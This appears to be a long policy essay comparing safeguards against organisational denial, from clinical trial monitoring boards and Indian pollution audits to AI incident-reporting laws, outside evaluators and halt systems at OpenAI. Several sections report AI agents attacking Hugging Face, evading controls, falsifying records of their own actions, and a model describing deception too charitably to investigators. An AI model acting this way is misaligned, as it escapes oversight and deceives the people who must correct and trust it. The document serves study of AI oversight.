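Devil's advocates may still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared them with dialectic inquiry, in which a group develops a rival plan from opposing assumptions. Among 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make a plan. Both methods use assigned dissent, so this result does not conflict with Nemeth's.

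These experiments measured how people thought, searched and planned. They did not directly measure whether people would accept a warning when acting on it would hurt their interests. An organisation also cannot order an employee to disagree sincerely. It can make sure that someone who already disagrees attends the meeting, but this may not affect the decision. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers overruled two sincere dissenters who were in the room.

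### Boards that can recommend stopping a clinical trial

Implicatory denial requires a different remedy, because the people involved already accept the finding. Many clinical trials have an independent data and safety monitoring board that examines the results as the trial runs. The board usually agrees in advance how large a difference between the groups would justify stopping. This threshold is highest early on, when a few deaths can greatly change the result.

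The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Survivors with these irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors assumed that suppressing the beats would save lives. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that drug companies' financial interests also distorted research on these drugs. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST, so the trial's board was not advising a company about its own product.

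The investigators in a trial of heart arrhythmia drugs had planned to test only whether the drugs helped. In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman recount that the trial's monitoring board met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, and added a limit for harm. The limit was advisory, so the board could recommend stopping the trial before the results crossed it or continuing after they did.

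In September 1988 the board saw its first results. Three of 576 patients in one group had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 in the other. If the treatments were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 1,200 trials. But the board took no action and planned to meet again in six months.

The board members had chosen to see the groups only as X and Y, so they did not know which group was taking the drugs. This guarded against one of the four signs of denial, applying a stricter standard to unwelcome results, because they could not tell which results were unwelcome. But it also kept them from acting sooner on signs of harm than on signs of benefit, which a board might reasonably want to do.

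The September 1988 results would have crossed the limit for harm, but they were incomplete. Including the deaths that clinics had not yet reported, the count would have been 10 against 22, which was within the limit. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20. Waiting was therefore defensible, though the board did not know at the time how many deaths were missing.

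The centre handling the data summarised it every month, and in January 1989 it told the sponsor that the difference between the groups had grown. The board learned on 2 March that the patients taking the drugs were doing worse. It asked staff to verify who had received which treatment and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. These checks confirmed the result, and at its April meeting the board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. By then 56 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 on placebo.

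The board told the sponsor the same day, and the investigators heard a day later. The board acknowledged the alarming result by checking it and then acting on it. But during the delay since September, at least 11 more patients on the two drugs had died suddenly, although some might have died without the drugs.

The board let the trial of a third drug, moricizine, continue because few patients had taken it and the early results slightly favoured it. The investigators added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment, which until then had none. In July 1991 the board recommended stopping this trial too, after 15 patients on moricizine and three on placebo had died suddenly in their first two weeks of treatment.

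### When boards wait and when they are wrong to stop

Other boards have faced the same choice with different results. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) reviewed trials in which an early trend suggested harm.

| Trial | What the board saw | What it did | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMISE, a heart-failure drug | Evidence of harm steadily approached the limit | Waited for the result to cross it | 168 of 561 patients died on the drug, and 127 of 527 on placebo |
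| VEST, another heart-failure drug | A survival benefit had become extremely unlikely | Continued and checked more often | 292 of 1,275 died on the higher dose, and 242 of 1,283 on placebo |
| CARET, beta-carotene to prevent lung cancer | More cancers and deaths, but still inside the limit | Recommended stopping, partly because a Finnish trial had found similar harm | Treatment ended 21 months early |
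| HERS, hormone therapy | An 80% higher risk of heart disease after one year | Continued | No difference in risk by four years |
| ISIS-1, a beta-blocker after a heart attack | More deaths on the drug at first | Continued | 15% lower mortality on the drug |

PROMISE and VEST are the most troubling cases because patients went on taking a drug after the trial's board had reason to think it would not help them live longer. DeMets and colleagues defend the delay in PROMISE by arguing that the drug improved heart function and that some patients might have accepted a higher risk of death for a better daily life. In VEST, an earlier, smaller trial had suggested that the drug more than halved mortality, so a weak result might not have changed doctors' minds.

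These are serious reasons, but the people bearing the risk did not know what the board knew. A board that waits for proof strong enough to persuade every doctor may fail the patients already in its trial. But in ISIS-1, stopping at the first bad trend would have deprived later patients of a useful drug. A stopping limit set in advance helps a board avoid both mistakes, though the board still needs judgement. CARET's board was probably right to stop before reaching its limit, because it had evidence from outside the trial.

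These boards also depend on others to act on their advice. CAST's steering committee accepted its board's recommendation, and *Design and rationale of the Danish trial of beta-blocker treatment* also leaves the decision to stop to the trial's steering committee. Some boards have less guidance than CAST's had. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol for a trial of sepsis treatments, sets a rule for stopping early if a treatment works but none for stopping if it does harm. The trial's board can still act on safety concerns, but without an agreed limit on harm it may find it easier to keep waiting.

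The evidence for monitoring boards is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody has randomly assigned boards to some trials and not others. The cases show that a board can help stop a harmful treatment that doctors believe in, but they don't show how many deaths boards prevent on average.

### Findings without action, and powers without facts

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat that doubled the rate of inspections at a random set of plants. It is a good test of whether finding more violations is enough to make plants comply. The regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as the others, but they complied only slightly more.

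One reason was that the regulator saved its severe penalties for extreme polluters. Among plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants above ten times the limit, more than 70% were. This may also explain why honest audits reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants but did not significantly raise the share of readings within the limits.

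The regulator's leniency towards smaller violations could be implicatory denial, but it could also be a sensible use of limited staff. Inspectors normally chose which plants to visit, and the extra random visits were less likely to find extreme polluters because inspectors could not use what they knew. In the audit trial, by contrast, randomness helped because it stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that nearly one in five posts at India's national pollution regulator was still vacant in May 2025.

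Publishing results may put more pressure on a regulator. In Maharashtra, officials rate large plants from one to five stars and post the ratings online. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that publicly rated plants are more likely to receive a notice on which the regulator can take legal action. A notice is only a first step, and the pilot results do not show that rated plants polluted less.

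A board that can stop something, or recommend stopping it, has the reverse problem if it does not get the facts. In September 1988, reports that were merely late made the difference between the CAST groups look larger than it was. If the board had recommended stopping then, its evidence would have weakened once the reports arrived. If Helen Toner's account of OpenAI is right, its directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not rely on what he told them about safety.

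## Safeguards AI developers have against each form of denial

AI companies and their regulators have adopted versions of most of these designs, including outside assessors, protected reports and committees with the power to stop work. In most of these versions, though, the company still decides who can look, how much they see or what happens after a bad result.

### Duties to report incidents

Reporting laws address literal denial by requiring developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

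| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU code | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia about the Medicare breach, so any of these deadlines would have forced an earlier report if the breach had qualified. It probably would not have qualified in California. SB 53 covers loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured, and a model's deception of its developer if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Breaking into a statistics website fits neither description well. The reports go to the state's emergency services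 office, not to the victim, and the public cannot request them.

The Californian deadline runs from the day the company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents less will discover fewer incidents and have fewer deadlines to meet. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. The American fines are also small. For any company large enough to fall under the RAISE Act, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

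Companies also have to decide which models the rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might evade oversight. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The framework might still cover their internal use because they evaded controls, but OpenAI would be the first to decide. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitoring, employees and users can each trigger an incident investigation under OpenAI's response plan.

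SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose work concerns catastrophic risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a colleague with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response, and brief their directors every quarter. If companies hold these briefings, directors will find it harder to claim that they weren't told.

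SB 53 does not clearly protect an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. Two of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed say they were punished for doing this. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. SB 53 also offers no reward, unlike the financial law that seems to have reduced fraud, and it does not require a manager to act on a warning.

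### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigator can find what a company would leave out, but only where the company lets them look. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed test of this so far. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

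They established that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the records contained small successful fakes. An account written only by OpenAI might have included all this, but readers would have had less reason to trust it.

The quality of the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep sharing data. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" as a result (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a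 deeper problem*). If OpenAI had kept to its original plan of one two-day visit, the investigators would have had about a fifth of the transcripts and a partly mistaken view of the attack.

OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore study what the agents did, but they could not properly examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June or resumed it on 7 July, which are the decisions where denial is most likely.

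Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught the model describing a plainly deceptive act too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them elsewhere.

Although METR accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, it took no fee, so it avoided the most obvious pressure on the auditors in Gujarat, whose clients paid them. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company for the next invitation. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay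 on their good side".

### What became of "employee-like access"

In February 2023, OpenAI said that efforts like its own should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes this line and says the company did not appear to have followed up on it. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

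Bargaining over the terms began within a week, when outside experts published a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for evaluators who would work inside OpenAI and Anthropic (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). OpenAI then published its own principles, which include time to fix a problem before assessors make it public (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought control over what evaluators could publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which relays the story, adds that Anthropic admitted to approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI said it was protecting confidential information.

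On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The access is deeper than most evaluators have had before but less than an employee has, as Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would exclude a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

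Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six for four months. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

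Goodfire is a less obvious choice as an independent check, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz concludes that the programme is welcome but does not meet Altman's pledge.

Some of the new terms make literal denial harder. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Under the November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

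A dispute began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). In November the company had listed four claims for Apollo to assess, including whether models had tried to undermine safeguards during internal use. If Meinke is right, the scope has shrunk a great deal since then. But the assessment has two stages, and the dispute may concern only the first. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says the team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so its reports should eventually help settle the dispute.

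### Stating the assumptions before the test

Thresholds set in advance make interpretive denial harder, but a company can still dispute what a score means. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers also publish the assumptions behind their tests and give reasons for them, which outside experts would review. For a test of whether a model could help to build a weapon, there are three main assumptions:

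- The developer has thought of all the important ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real thing.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.

If a company had to defend these points before testing, it could not easily dismiss a bad score by saying that the questions covered only textbook knowledge. It would also have to explain in advance why a good score would be reassuring.

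Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development whenever the assumptions are inadequate, and they concede that developers cannot yet justify many of them, especially for models that might cause harm by acting on their own. As written, the proposal could stop most work on the strongest models, which supporters of a pause would welcome and companies would resist. A weaker but still useful version would let developers run tests with doubtful assumptions but not cite the results as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so under this rule it could not have relied on the absence of evidence to avoid the misalignment safeguards.

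Chris Painter, METR's policy director, describes a similar weakness in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). He distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails. Only the second method can show an upper limit, but companies' public statements easily blur the two. He wants far more outside experts to review whether the tests support the conclusions.

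A safety case puts the whole argument that a system is safe in one place, and other dangerous industries already require them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" rather than something it could already write.

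A safety case is meant to show that a system is safe, so it could become a polished form of interpretive denial. Research on devil's advocates suggests that a colleague assigned to criticise a safety case would help less than someone who really doubts it. Transluce will see safety-case documents during its pilot, but its task is to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, not to approve or reject the case.

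Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The trial in Gujarat suggests that how well these audits work will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. A yearly audit will also be too slow to check each decision. Only six weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor could at best have examined how the company handled alerts in general.

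Auditors may also be hard to find. AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of audit. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the lowest resembles the outside testing that companies already use. Some people read the EU's rules as implying a need for independent auditors. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

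### Who settles what a framework means

Even a threshold published in advance gives little protection if the company can later decide what it meant. Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the people who confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy therefore worked for the company that wanted to release it.

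SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so in principle an outsider makes the final decision about whether they have complied. But only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project has no way to get a court to rule on its complaint. A lawsuit might also take years, and the company would have replaced the model several times by then.

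An easier safeguard comes from contract law, where courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. An AI company could likewise follow the stricter reading of its framework until it has amended the text. The amendment would apply only to models it has not yet tested. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to put the misalignment safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex before clarifying its wording. A badly drafted rule might occasionally delay a harmless model, but the company could prevent this by asking an outside reviewer to look for ambiguities before testing begins.

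SB 53 may encourage weak, vague commitments, because it leaves most of a framework's content to the company, and a developer that promises little in vague language runs less legal risk than one that sets a clear number. Several developers have already loosened or revised their commitments.

### What made OpenAI stop

Remedies for implicatory denial have to make people act on a result they already accept. The usual approach is a capability threshold that triggers safeguards or a halt, which Painter calls an if-then commitment. People who think the danger is remote should have little reason to object, because the commitment requires nothing of them if they are right. He also says that such policies lead companies to hire more safety and security staff, since missing safeguards could one day delay a product.

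Early versions had an escape clause for a company that believed others had already made AI intolerably dangerous and that stopping alone would make matters worse. The company could continue, but would have to warn the authorities, tell the public and call for government intervention. The clause is more demanding than the familiar excuse that a rival would release something similar anyway, because the company has to say openly that the danger is real and imminent.

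OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a leading company can stop expensive work. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In August, OpenAI cited the attack and its preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability as its reasons.

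The second reason is closer to how a framework is supposed to work, because it was a test result about a model that had not yet hurt anyone. But it is impossible to tell whether that result would have been enough on its own. By then there was a victim outside OpenAI, and 15 state attorneys general were writing to the company. OpenAI faced no similar pressure in June, when its staff let a hacking test continue.

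The September pause is better evidence of a change. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI has described no wider response to a similar sighting in late May, but this time it halted its most important work. This was acknowledgement in Cohen's sense, although Congress and the press were watching OpenAI closely in September. Research on near misses gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI would still pause after a year without a scandal.

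No outside body ordered either pause or decided when it should end. OpenAI also says that it loses ground to competitors if it stops alone. Around the start of December, it proposed shared limits that all developers would have to meet before building more capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Shared limits would weaken the argument about competitors, but the proposal does not set the first threshold. Until someone sets it, a company could support the limits and carry on as before.

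### The halt system and the people who can use it

OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is useful, but the July attack lasted for days because nobody at OpenAI had noticed it, not mainly because stopping it was slow. On 27 June, staff could have stopped the test but decided not to.

The newer monitoring rules address those failures more directly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff handling the most severe alerts then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the 35 seconds add about 1% to the delay. The rule that the team is "expected to pause" matters more than the switch, but it is weaker than an automatic halt because a manager could tell the team to continue.

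The board is the last internal check. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and had advised METR on the original idea of if-then commitments.

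The website calls this a structural conflict of interest, which is fair because most of the directors are responsible for the success of a business they may have to restrain. Kolter and Christiano could still have a large influence on a small committee. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the August pause, so the public has little evidence of how the directors use their power. Transluce's unredacted findings will at least give the directors information that does not pass through OpenAI's executives, which Helen Toner said the earlier board lacked.

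### How the AI versions compare

The table sets these arrangements beside the field evidence for similar designs.

| Form of denial | Design | Evidence from other fields | AI version | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Auditors whom the inspected company does not choose or pay | Strong: a randomised trial in Gujarat cut false reports of compliance by about 80% | METR and Transluce work at OpenAI without a fee | OpenAI chooses the assessors and controls their access |
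| Literal | Protection or rewards for employees who report | Moderate: rewards seem to reduce financial fraud | SB 53's ban on retaliation and its anonymous channel | No reward, and no clear protection for talking to evaluators |
| Interpretive | Criteria named before the result | Moderate: fewer heart trials reported success after registration began, perhaps partly for other reasons | Capability thresholds, and safety cases in an early form | The company interprets and amends its own wording |
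| Implicatory | An agreed limit, and a board that can recommend stopping | Weak to moderate: detailed cases, but no randomised trial | If-then commitments, the halt system and OpenAI's safety committee | Executives can reject advice, and no outsider can order a halt |

AI companies have copied the best-supported design least faithfully. Gujarat's auditors became more honest under four rules used together: they were assigned at random, they were not paid by the company they audited, a sample of their work was repeated, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. The embedded assessors have a version of only the payment rule, since some take no payment from the company. Random assignment might be impractical while so few organisations can do the work, but a government or an industry fund could still choose the assessor.

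### False alarms, delays and secrets

Each safeguard has drawbacks, and a company that points them out is not necessarily in denial. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. It also reported that moving work into more secure environments was very costly and delayed its research. Some of that work was safety research, although OpenAI says it moved safety projects first.

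False alarms could become a larger problem. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day and one crosses a serious boundary. A monitor that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would still raise about ten false alarms for each true one. If every alarm stops a team's work for half an hour, staff will soon want to dismiss them quickly, which is how normalization of deviance begins. The company can reduce this risk by checking alarms in stages, as OpenAI does, and by recording how many dismissed alarms later prove real.

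Outside assessors could also leak trade secrets or publish details that help someone else's agents break out, so companies have good reason to screen them and to delay publishing a security flaw until it is repaired. These reasons are weaker when the finding is about a decision. If assessors discover that a manager ignored an alert, criminals have no flaw to exploit, and a delay mainly protects the company's reputation. Companies could also let assessors speak freely to employees without letting them publish everything they learn. The assessors could then tell readers whether the redactions changed their conclusions, as METR did in August.

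Delays also affect outside assessors, some of whom told Axios in July that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often work through a connection that limits how many questions they can ask. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that release is no longer the most important moment to test, since a model can do harm during training or internal tests. Testing at those earlier stages would give outside assessors more time, but it would also bring them closer to the company's most valuable secrets.

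### The incentive to test less

The most serious problem arises when a result has consequences but testing is optional. Suppose a thorough test has a 10% chance of showing that a new model needs extra safeguards, and adding them would delay the release at a cost of $500 million. The test then has an expected cost of $50 million, plus the cost of running it. A company that skips the test avoids both costs and can truthfully say that it has seen no evidence of danger. Reporting deadlines that start when a problem is discovered also give companies a reason to avoid testing.

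The remedy is to treat a missing test like a bad result. The company would then face the $500 million delay for certain if it did not test, and an expected cost of $50 million if it did. Anthropic came close to this when it put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI did something similar by rating GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking. Both companies acted voluntarily, and for one type of risk at a time.

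A company under such a rule could still run a weak test. If the test caught only one dangerous model in five, the expected cost of testing would fall from $50 million to $10 million, and the system card would look much the same. Someone outside the company would need to repeat a sample of the tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Under the November agreements, Transluce can run some of its own tests at OpenAI, but only on the models that OpenAI makes available.
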